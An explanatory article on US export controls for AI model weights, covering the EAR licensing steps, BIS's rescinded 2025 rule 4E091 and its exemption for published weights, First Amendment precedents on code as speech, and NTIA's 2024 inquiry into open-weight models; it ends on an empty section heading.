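# Export controls on AI model weights and the open-weight debate

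## How US export law treats model weights

Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go to a foreign country or a foreign person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For AI, BIS began with hardware, tightening controls from October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, BIS issued a rule that put the weights of AI models under export control for the first time. The next administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The rescission left open whether governments should license the transfer of the most capable models' weights, and whether weights that anyone can download should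 be exempt.

### Weights, and why a file is harder to control than a chip

A model's weights are the numbers it uses in its calculations. Developers first write an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The outputs are mostly meaningless until the model is trained on large quantities of data, while an algorithm repeatedly scores the outputs and adjusts the weights to improve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the short-lived rule on weights, explains that weights are worth guarding because producing a new set for a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, whereas architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

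The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Intermediate options include giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model's components gradually.

Developers lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote a 2024 report on open weights, points out that a developer cannot take published weights back or see what people do with them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but users who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model,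 which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch, and it can remove the developer's safeguards. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, for instance with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can still monitor traffic and cut off an account.

Chips are easier to police than model weights because they are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and installed. Unlike a smuggled chip, a stolen weights file can easily be copied any number of times, so a single leak can be permanent. However, a very large model still needs data-centre hardware to run, and NTIA expects legal measures such as takedown requests to work better against such models than against small ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,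 likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The steps an exporter follows

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company that wants to send weights abroad first determines whether the item or the activity is "subject to the EAR". If neither is, the company has no obligations under these rules. Most things made in or sent from the United States are subject to them. The exceptions include published material and items that other agencies control exclusively, such as the weapons data that the State Department handles.

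Next the exporter looks for the item on the control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the kind of item and the government's reasons for controlling it. In 4E091, the number BIS created for weights in 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for "technology", which in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Encryption programs are listed under 5D002, where the D stands for software. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. Now that 4E091 has been rescinded, weights have no entry of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the rescission left the underlying statute and regulations intact, so BIS could write another.

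Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will receive it. In an example from Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, sending controlled technical information to a Canadian in Canada may require no licence, while sending it to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited outright. If a licence is needed, the exporter checks the licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for transfers that meet set conditions. The exporter applies to BIS only if no exception fits.

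Officials then start from a stated policy for that item and destination. They grant the licence under a presumption of approval unless they find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, which for many exporters amounts to a ban. They review other applications case by case, without a presumption. For model weights, the 2025 rule required officials to consider the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

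A licence requirement can also arise without anything leaving the country. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency (a "deemed export"). Peter Junger, a law professor whose 1990s class covered encryption, worried that such rules might force him to turn away foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

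Whether the deemed-export rule covers model weights depends on whether they are object code or technology, which is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes. An American laboratory can therefore give weights to a foreign engineer in California without a licence if they are object code, but may need one if they are technology. The essay argues that they are probably technology, because weights and architecture together make up the entire working model. BIS took the same view when it classified weights under 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

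BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without using the control list, by sending it a confidential "is-informed" letter that specifies the kind of transaction covered. In June 2026 Anthropic received one covering two of its closed models. Under the foreign direct product rule, certain items made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant built with them, are also subject to the EAR. A factory in Taiwan that makes AI chips on American equipment may therefore need a BIS licence to sell them to China, even if the chips never enter the United States.

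### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

These controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, and publishing an item can remove it from the regulations' scope. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include making it available in libraries, at open conferences, or on public websites. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter here which of the two weights are.

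A developer that posts its weights for free download therefore stops at the first step. The file needs no ECCN or licence, and its destination is irrelevant. The section doesn't require the developer to ask permission before posting, and it applies in the same way to all models, however powerful. If the developer instead kept the file private and emailed it to a foreign customer, the remaining steps would apply.

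Licence terms affect whether an open-weight model counts as published only if they restrict further sharing, because the regulation refers to *dissemination*, which does not cover use. A model should still count as published if its licence forbids military applications but lets anyone pass the file along. It should not count if the licence forbids recipients to share the file, or if the weights go only to approved researchers. This question does not arise for most popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models use permissive open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63), which allow free redistribution.

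It is unclear which conditions on sharing count as restrictions. Some licences, for example, require each new recipient to accept the same terms. Even the MIT licence requires people who pass on a program to include its copyright notice, so treating every condition as a restriction would bring most open-source software back under export control, which can hardly be the purpose of the section. A ban on sharing with named countries or companies looks much more like the kind of restriction the drafters had in mind. This has the slightly perverse result that a cautious developer can become subject to export licensing by limiting who may receive its model, when it would have stayed outside the system by setting no limits. It is also unclear how binding such licence terms are, since weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author.

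BIS has already made two exceptions to the exclusion. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to turn into a gun. BIS could easily draft a third exception for powerful model weights, but it is less certain whether that exception would survive in court.

### Are weights speech?

Just Security gives two reasons for exempting public material: controlling information that is already widely available would be futile, and it would obstruct research and public debate. The second is also a constitutional concern. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which bar people from speaking until an official approves. If posting weights is speech, requiring a licence first is a prior restraint.

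The closest precedents come from encryption. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its human-readable source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. Responsibility for civilian encryption then moved to the Commerce Department, whose rules counted posting such code online as an export and denied it the exemption that other published software received. The rules still exempted printed code, but not the same code on a floppy disk.

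In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though it could also make a computer do something. The judges then applied three conditions that the Supreme Court had set for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Any restraint must last only a brief, specified time; a court must be able to review it quickly; and the government must go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, after which no deadline applied, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software "surely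 is not" expressive. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought that encryption code was a tool and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The well-known *Bernstein* opinion is not binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

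The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still precedent. Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and Commerce had ruled that four of the five he submitted were subject to export controls. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It did not strike down the export rules. It said judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free expression if the government shows that the harms are real and that the rule will actually reduce them. The court sent the case back to the lower court because Commerce had relaxed the rules in the meantime.

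Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, argues that this reasoning does not carry over to weights. Programmers read source code, but even a skilled engineer learns little from a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. He therefore considers weights closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* majority expressly left aside. He answers the broader language in *Junger* with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. He allows for exceptions, since a limit on weights could infringe the rights of people who need them to use a model, and someone might post weights as a protest against regulation.

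Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a claim to count as pure speech because they model expressive activity. Restrictions on them would then face the strictest level of judicial review. That argument seems unconvincing for a file no person can read, though researchers who publish weights for others to study have a better case than companies that publish them as a product.

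The newest appellate ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), helps the government. Defense Distributed challenged the state's ban on distributing 3D-printable gun files. The judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). They dismissed the suit because the company had not alleged enough facts to show that its files expressed anything. A developer defending the release of weights in that circuit would also have to allege facts showing that the weights are expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates must meet any such extra requirement to be protected, and argued that the appeals courts are split.

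Because the law is unsettled, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The *Freedman* conditions are the natural place to start. They would set a firm deadline for each decision, provide quick access to a judge, and require the government to prove its case. Mark and Scher think that a regime for approving model releases could pass constitutional review, but they expect it to need a new statute and worry that agency procedure is too slow for AI. By contrast, BIS can send an is-informed letter in secret and without warning, and anyone who objects must then sue. If a court treated weights as speech, a letter that blocked their publication would be among the hardest restrictions to defend.

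## Commerce's 2024 inquiry into open weights and its conclusions

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and then send the President a report with recommendations. The order defined these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Export control was one of the policies NTIA could consider.

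### What NTIA asked and what it heard

On 26 February, NTIA published nine questions for public comment in the Federal Register (2024), with responses due by 27 March. It asked how to define openness, how the risks and benefits of open and closed models compare, which safeguards work, and what the government should do. Some sub-questions covered the hardest parts of the debate: how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and whether the amount of computing used in training (the order had a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations) is a good guide to risk. NTIA received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024).

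Meta (2024), which publishes the Llama models, argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer and that closed weights can leak or be stolen anyway. It expected foreign developers to take the place of American companies if the United States restricted them. As a warning, it cited the old export limits on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later rolled back. But Meta didn't favour releasing every model, and had withheld Audiobox, which generates audio, partly because people might use it to impersonate others.

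Chilson and Whitehair (2024) went further in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, written for the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit. They wanted the law to treat open and closed models alike and to punish harmful uses after the fact. Their main evidence was the success of open-source software, which one review had found in 96% of 1,607 commercial codebases. They also argued that weights are speech, relying on a 1996 trial-court ruling in Bernstein's case that compared object code to the roll of a player piano. The software analogy is imperfect because, as Meta acknowledged in its own submission, the developer of an open model can't issue patches as a software company can.

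The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, proposed in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that developers should release weights only when they can be confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. MIRI thought the models of early 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it accepted that open access helps outside researchers study them, but it worried about setting a precedent for stronger models. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) likewise urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

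OpenAI (2024), which sells access to closed models, gave the most concrete example of what a developer loses by publishing weights. With Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if it had published the models' weights. OpenAI wanted developers of the most expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed, but it did not ask for a ban on open weights. For open releases, it wanted the tests to include versions fine-tuned the way a malicious user might.

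### Marginal risk

Most commenters accepted marginal risk as the right yardstick. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed in July, sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

1. Open models must pose more of it than comparable closed models do.
2. Large foundation models must pose more of it than smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines, do.
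3. Future open models must add to what people can already do with the open models on the internet. This condition matters mainly for restrictions, since a restriction can do little about weights that are already out.

Phishing, an example from Meta's submission, illustrates the comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang steals 100 passwords a month with search engines and ordinary hacking tools. It could steal 130 with a closed model before the provider closed its account, or 150 with an existing open model. If a developer published a better model that raised the total to 160, the release would add only 10 passwords a month, measured against the existing open model. Meta would then take account of defences. If two-step logins made nine in ten stolen passwords useless, the release would give the gang one more usable password a month.

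Without precise figures, Meta and NTIA drew different conclusions about phishing. Meta thought language models did not necessarily increase the risk, because criminals can write phishing emails without AI and the best defences work whether a person or a model wrote the email. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. NTIA's view seems more plausible. Phishing depends on volume, so cheaper and more convincing emails can produce more victims even if the technique is old.

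Under the third condition, a regulator who compares each release only with the last could also miss accumulated harm. Ten successive releases that each add 10 passwords add 100 in total, yet no single release would look worth restricting. This could happen even though NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

### The evidence in July 2024

NTIA found that open models could plausibly aid cyberattacks, but it found little proof of a large marginal effect. Attackers could use the models to write malware or find software flaws. But they could already download capable hacking tools such as Metasploit for free, and some might not bother to change methods that already worked. Open models also help defenders, since a company can fine-tune one to detect intrusions without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. NTIA concluded that the marginal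 risk was unclear and probably depended on the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, helped with biological or chemical weapons more than information already on the internet did. An attacker with a good design would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA was more concerned about future models, especially those trained on confidential or carefully selected biological data. It singled out biological design tools, which can generate new designs, whereas chatbots mostly repeat known information. Most of these tools were well below the order's size threshold.

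NTIA found the clearest increase in marginal risk in AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which open image models had made much cheaper to produce. One of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters. A rule limited to models with tens of billions of parameters would therefore also have missed the best-documented harm in the inquiry.

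For export policy, the central worry was that rival governments could use American weights in military and intelligence work. They would save the cost of training, which would partly defeat the chip controls. NTIA couldn't say how much this would help them compared with their own research. It also noted that the state-linked hackers in OpenAI's example had chosen closed models even though open ones were available, which complicated that worry.

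The benefits were uncertain too. Open weights let start-ups build products without paying to train a model, but NTIA doubted that they would do much to reduce the largest companies' dominance in the most advanced models. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Companies might even use open releases to make their own technology the standard.

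The case was stronger for research, where outsiders with the weights can look for flaws, audit a developer's safety claims and study how a model works internally, though they may still lack the computing power or training data they need. Open models can also help protect privacy, since a hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patient records in-house. But models sometimes memorise personal information from their training data, and NTIA considered the extent of this an open question.

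### Three options and a recommendation

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. Restriction could mean a ban on publication, export controls on widely available weights, licences for companies that receive the weights, or a staged release that widens access as evidence comes in.

The case for restriction was that it could keep dangerous biological models away from people who lack the skill to build their own, and could deny rival states a free base for their research. NTIA weighed this against the loss of transparency and safety research, the likelihood that talent and investment would move abroad, and a possible First Amendment problem. If foreign developers published comparable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, so export limits would depend heavily on agreement with other countries.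 NTIA thought narrow restrictions would have smaller drawbacks than broad ones but could also miss important risks.

Promoting openness, for instance through subsidies or government purchasing, would put the least regulatory burden on developers. NTIA objected that this approach would leave officials less able to understand emerging risks or respond to them. The agency instead chose monitoring and recommended no restriction "at this time". It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

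The recommended programme had three steps. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and tests of both open and closed models. It would compare that evidence with indicators and thresholds for each risk. If marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, it would restrict access to certain models or take other measures, such as controlling laboratory materials.

NTIA named several kinds of indicator:

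- **Early warnings:** the abilities of the best closed models, and how quickly open models are catching up on complex tasks.
- **Technical signs:** whether a model handles several kinds of data, whether AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, and how often a model invents facts or shows racial bias.
- **Social signs:** how widely people have adopted a system, and how easily they can buy materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI.

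It also listed ten factors for deciding which models deserve attention, including parameter count, training computation, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, and measured performance. A threshold based on a single number, such as parameter count, would go out of date. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 already beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

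An appendix applies the method to weapons. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to obtain. If the task required a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could do it, officials would consider restricting models even if the materials were heavily regulated. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration and left the actual ones for others to set.

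### Whether waiting is safe

Waiting for evidence may mean acting too late, since a developer cannot recall published weights. MIRI pointed out that developers have no reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities even after training. People keep finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods, so a model that looked harmless at release may become dangerous later. NTIA conceded much of this, writing that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the models.

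NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If they usually gain an ability first, officials can test them and act before open models catch up. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* records that commenters disagreed about the interval's length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, thought it had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to eight months for GPT-3.5. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it again.

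If the shorter estimates are right, the plan looks fragile. NTIA published its report nine months after the executive order, and recommended gathering more evidence. Drafting a rule would have taken longer. The plan also assumes that officials can test closed models promptly, and that no open model gains a dangerous ability first.

Supporters of openness reply that restriction would certainly do harm, while its benefits are unproven. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that limits on open models would slow innovation and reduce competition without addressing the risks. NTIA added that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to determine whether it was justified. The point about foreign developers also weakens the argument from irreversibility, because an American licence prevents a permanent release only if nobody else publishes a similar model. This reply is weaker for a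 model far ahead of its foreign rivals, because restriction would at least delay such a release until they catch up. In 2024 NTIA considered many American open models more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere.

MIRI's standard is also hard to apply. If no test can rule out dangerous abilities, requiring confidence that a model lacks them could block almost any powerful model indefinitely. OpenAI suggested a more workable approach. If testing shows that a model is dangerous, its developer could first warn the operators of critical infrastructure or limit access, which would give society time to strengthen defences such as the screening of DNA orders. This approach doesn't assume that the weights must stay secret forever, but it depends on developers being willing to wait.

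President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, days after BIS had relied on NTIA's findings in its rule on weights. The monitoring system NTIA had recommended was not yet in place, and NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to track and respond to many of the risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved closer to the third option, encouraging open models and leaving release decisions to developers. Some testing continued at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones later that year. But the government does not appear to have adopted thresholds for when officials should act, so there was no agreed level of risk for restricting open models when they were measured in 2026.

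## The 4E091 licence requirement and its exemption for published weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first US export control on model weights. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The rule exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as closed models that ranked below the best open model by BIS's measure.

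### What needed a licence

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. BIS explained how to count operations using a one-layer network with N weights. Running one piece of data through the network takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens (words or parts of words). By that formula, a language model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

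Developers had to count fine-tuning as well as the main training run. BIS also tried to stop them from staying under the threshold by training on another model's outputs. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it. For example, a company might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model, a fifth of them on unpublished data from a closed model that took 7 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the new model would need a licence even though neither model reaches the threshold alone.

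The licence requirement applied to every destination, including close allies, and to transfers between companies within a foreign country. However, BIS let laboratories headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner destinations share the weights with their permanent foreign employees without a deemed-export licence under this control.

### Who could receive the weights

The 18 partners included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, but not India, Israel, Poland or Switzerland. Under the regulation, officials would review a licence application with a presumption of denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and these partners.

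BIS contradicted itself in the rule's preamble about how officials would review licence applications. In one passage it wrote that they would presume denial for every application, a line that Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) repeated. On the next page it wrote that they would presume approval for the partner destinations. The regulation, which companies have to follow, contains neither statement.

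Most recipients from the partner countries wouldn't have needed to apply because of a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let them hold the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A German company, for example, could have kept a controlled model in its data centre in Brazil. The exception didn't cover Brazilian companies, even for models kept in Germany.

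License Exception AIA came with demanding security conditions. The data centre had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

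The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. Copying a one-terabyte weights file in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. The limit makes sense for weights because the file is huge while the answers that a model sends to its users are small. Stealing the file at a rate suited to those answers would take a long time, giving the operator a chance to notice.

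### Weights trained abroad, and access over the internet

BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to weights trained outside the United States. The rule treated a data centre as a plant and its chips and servers as major components. If that equipment was advanced enough to be on the control list and was subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights it produced were also subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips that depended on US technology.

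An Indian company that trained a covered model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to another Indian company, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Without this rule, developers could have avoided the control by training abroad. But the rule also gave foreign developers a reason to look for chips that the United States didn't control, or to publish their weights, which would have exempted them.

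BIS put no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet. A developer could keep the weights in a secure data centre and let customers elsewhere send questions to the model, because the control depended on the physical location of the file. BIS expected this to spread the economic benefits of the best models while the developer kept its safeguards in place. This relies on the developer to notice misuse and cut off the account, as OpenAI did with the state-linked hackers it told NTIA about. It offers less protection against a customer who collects a model's answers and trains a rival model on them. The rule on generated data addressed that problem only by making the rival's developer count more operations, which would matter little to a developer willing to ignore American law.

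### Why BIS controlled closed weights

The case for the control is that a rival government needs thousands of advanced chips to train its own model, but could steal the weights of an existing one at almost no expense. BIS feared that, in the wrong hands, the most advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and military planning.

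BIS argued that because a leak can be permanent, a single one could be enough to cause serious harm, for instance if a terrorist group obtained the weights of an advanced model. BIS already knew of Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and weights would be easier to divert this way. BIS therefore wanted a licence requirement even for exports to allies, where it considered the risk lower but still real. It also hoped that delaying the spread of weights would give officials time to study each generation of models and prepare defences.

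BIS didn't extend this reasoning to weaker models, those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had already stored such models around the world, and foreign companies offered comparable ones, so a control would have achieved little. BIS expected the next generation, at or above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

I find the argument about permanent loss persuasive, but it supports good security more directly than it supports export licensing.

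Thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, and BIS observed that developers already kept their best closed weights to themselves. The control would therefore mostly have governed where American companies put copies of their weights to serve foreign customers, and how well they guarded those copies. These conditions would have been valuable, but they applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in California would have had no duty under 4E091 to guard them as carefully.

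### What Notes 1 and 2 exempted

Two notes to the entry set out the exemptions. Note 1 freed weights that a developer had published, which the general exclusion for published material would have done anyway. Its new element concerned derivatives. A company that downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result private has not published that result. Note 1 exempted it as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a figure from Note 2, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation says 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

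The figure in Note 2 was the number of operations a developer would have needed to match the best published model, using the most efficient published training methods. Note 2 exempted any closed model that took fewer operations to train. BIS saw no point in guarding such models, because an adversary could download the open one.

If matching the best open model would take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, Note 2 has no practical effect, because 4E091 starts at 10²⁶. A quarter of 4 × 10²⁵ is 10²⁵, so the limit for derivatives is the higher figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵. If someone then publishes a much stronger model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ no longer need a licence, and the limit for derivatives doubles to 5 × 10²⁵.

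| | Note 2 figure of 4 × 10²⁵ | Note 2 figure of 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Extra training allowed on an open model | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

One open release can therefore exempt several companies' closed models from the licence requirement. The publisher can be anyone, so a release by a Chinese company such as Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could exempt American closed weights. BIS also specified that the figure should not fall when training methods improve, so exporters would not lose an exemption they had relied on.

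In the preamble, BIS described Note 2 as exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the note compares training operations, which are only a rough measure of a model's power. With the figure at 2 × 10²⁶, a company with excellent private methods could use 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model far better than any open one and export it without a licence. A less efficient company could use 3 × 10²⁶ on a worse model and still need a licence. Exempting the stronger model is the more dangerous mistake, and it was a realistic possibility because closed developers, as BIS knew, had private methods that got more out of the same computing power.

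### Why open weights were exempt "for now"

BIS gave several reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks. It said independent researchers could study a model's safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation apps, that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS cited NTIA's report and promised to keep watching for heightened risks, but it set no level of risk at which it would reconsider the exemption.

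An American company that wanted to send a controlled model to one customer in Brazil needed a licence and would probably not have received one. Under the exemption, it could instead have posted the file online without a licence, where the customer and anyone in China could have downloaded it. BIS evidently anticipated this, because its guidelines for approved data centres state that they do not "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

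The exemption is hard to defend if the only aim was to keep weights away from adversaries, because publication causes the same permanent loss that BIS feared from theft. It makes more sense as a judgment about benefits and incentives. A private sale helps one buyer, while publication also helps researchers and defenders. A company that has spent heavily on training also has a strong reason not to give the weights away merely to avoid applying for a licence.

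That incentive is much weaker for a company that publishes its models as a business strategy, as Meta did with Llama, or that is trying to catch up with better-known rivals. BIS's assessment also depended on open models staying behind closed ones, and a company that published a model above the threshold would still have been exempt. The objection was therefore mostly theoretical in January 2025, but it would have become serious once someone published a model as dangerous as the controlled closed models. BIS would then have had to restrict publication, which raises First Amendment problems, or accept that controlling similar closed weights no longer did much good.

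### Training operations as a measure of capability

BIS chose to count training operations because research showed that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power tend to perform better. Developers can also tell in advance whether they will need a licence, because they set a computing budget before training starts. Test scores are available only after training, and they depend on which tests officials choose and how hard the developer tries to do well on them.

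But the relationship BIS cited holds for a fixed architecture, and developers keep changing their architectures and methods. A threshold that picks out the strongest models one year may miss equally strong ones the next. For this reason, NTIA had already warned against relying on a single number. The count also covers only training, so it misses any improvement from running a finished model longer on each question.

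One of BIS's own examples of a dangerous system was a specialised model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. But NTIA had found that most biological design tools were far smaller than leading general-purpose models, so many would probably have fallen outside 4E091, however useful they were to someone making a weapon.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year, so models that were no longer at the frontier would soon have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Note 2 would have raised the effective threshold, but only when open models improved. Counting training operations was a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, but it was too crude to be the sole test for whether a company needed a licence. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became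 available.

### How the control ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The announcement did not amend the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

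Eighteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule, including 4E091. The rescission, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated that it had never enforced the 2025 rule, so nobody can say from experience how well licensing weights this way would have worked.

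The new controls focus on the computing power used to train and run models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), they cover advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They can make it harder for those companies to train their own models, but they don't address the transfer of weights that someone else has already trained.

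4E091 remained in the regulations between the announcement and the formal rescission, but BIS did not use it. When officials wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, they sent the company an is-informed letter instead.

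## The 2026 disputes over closed and open models

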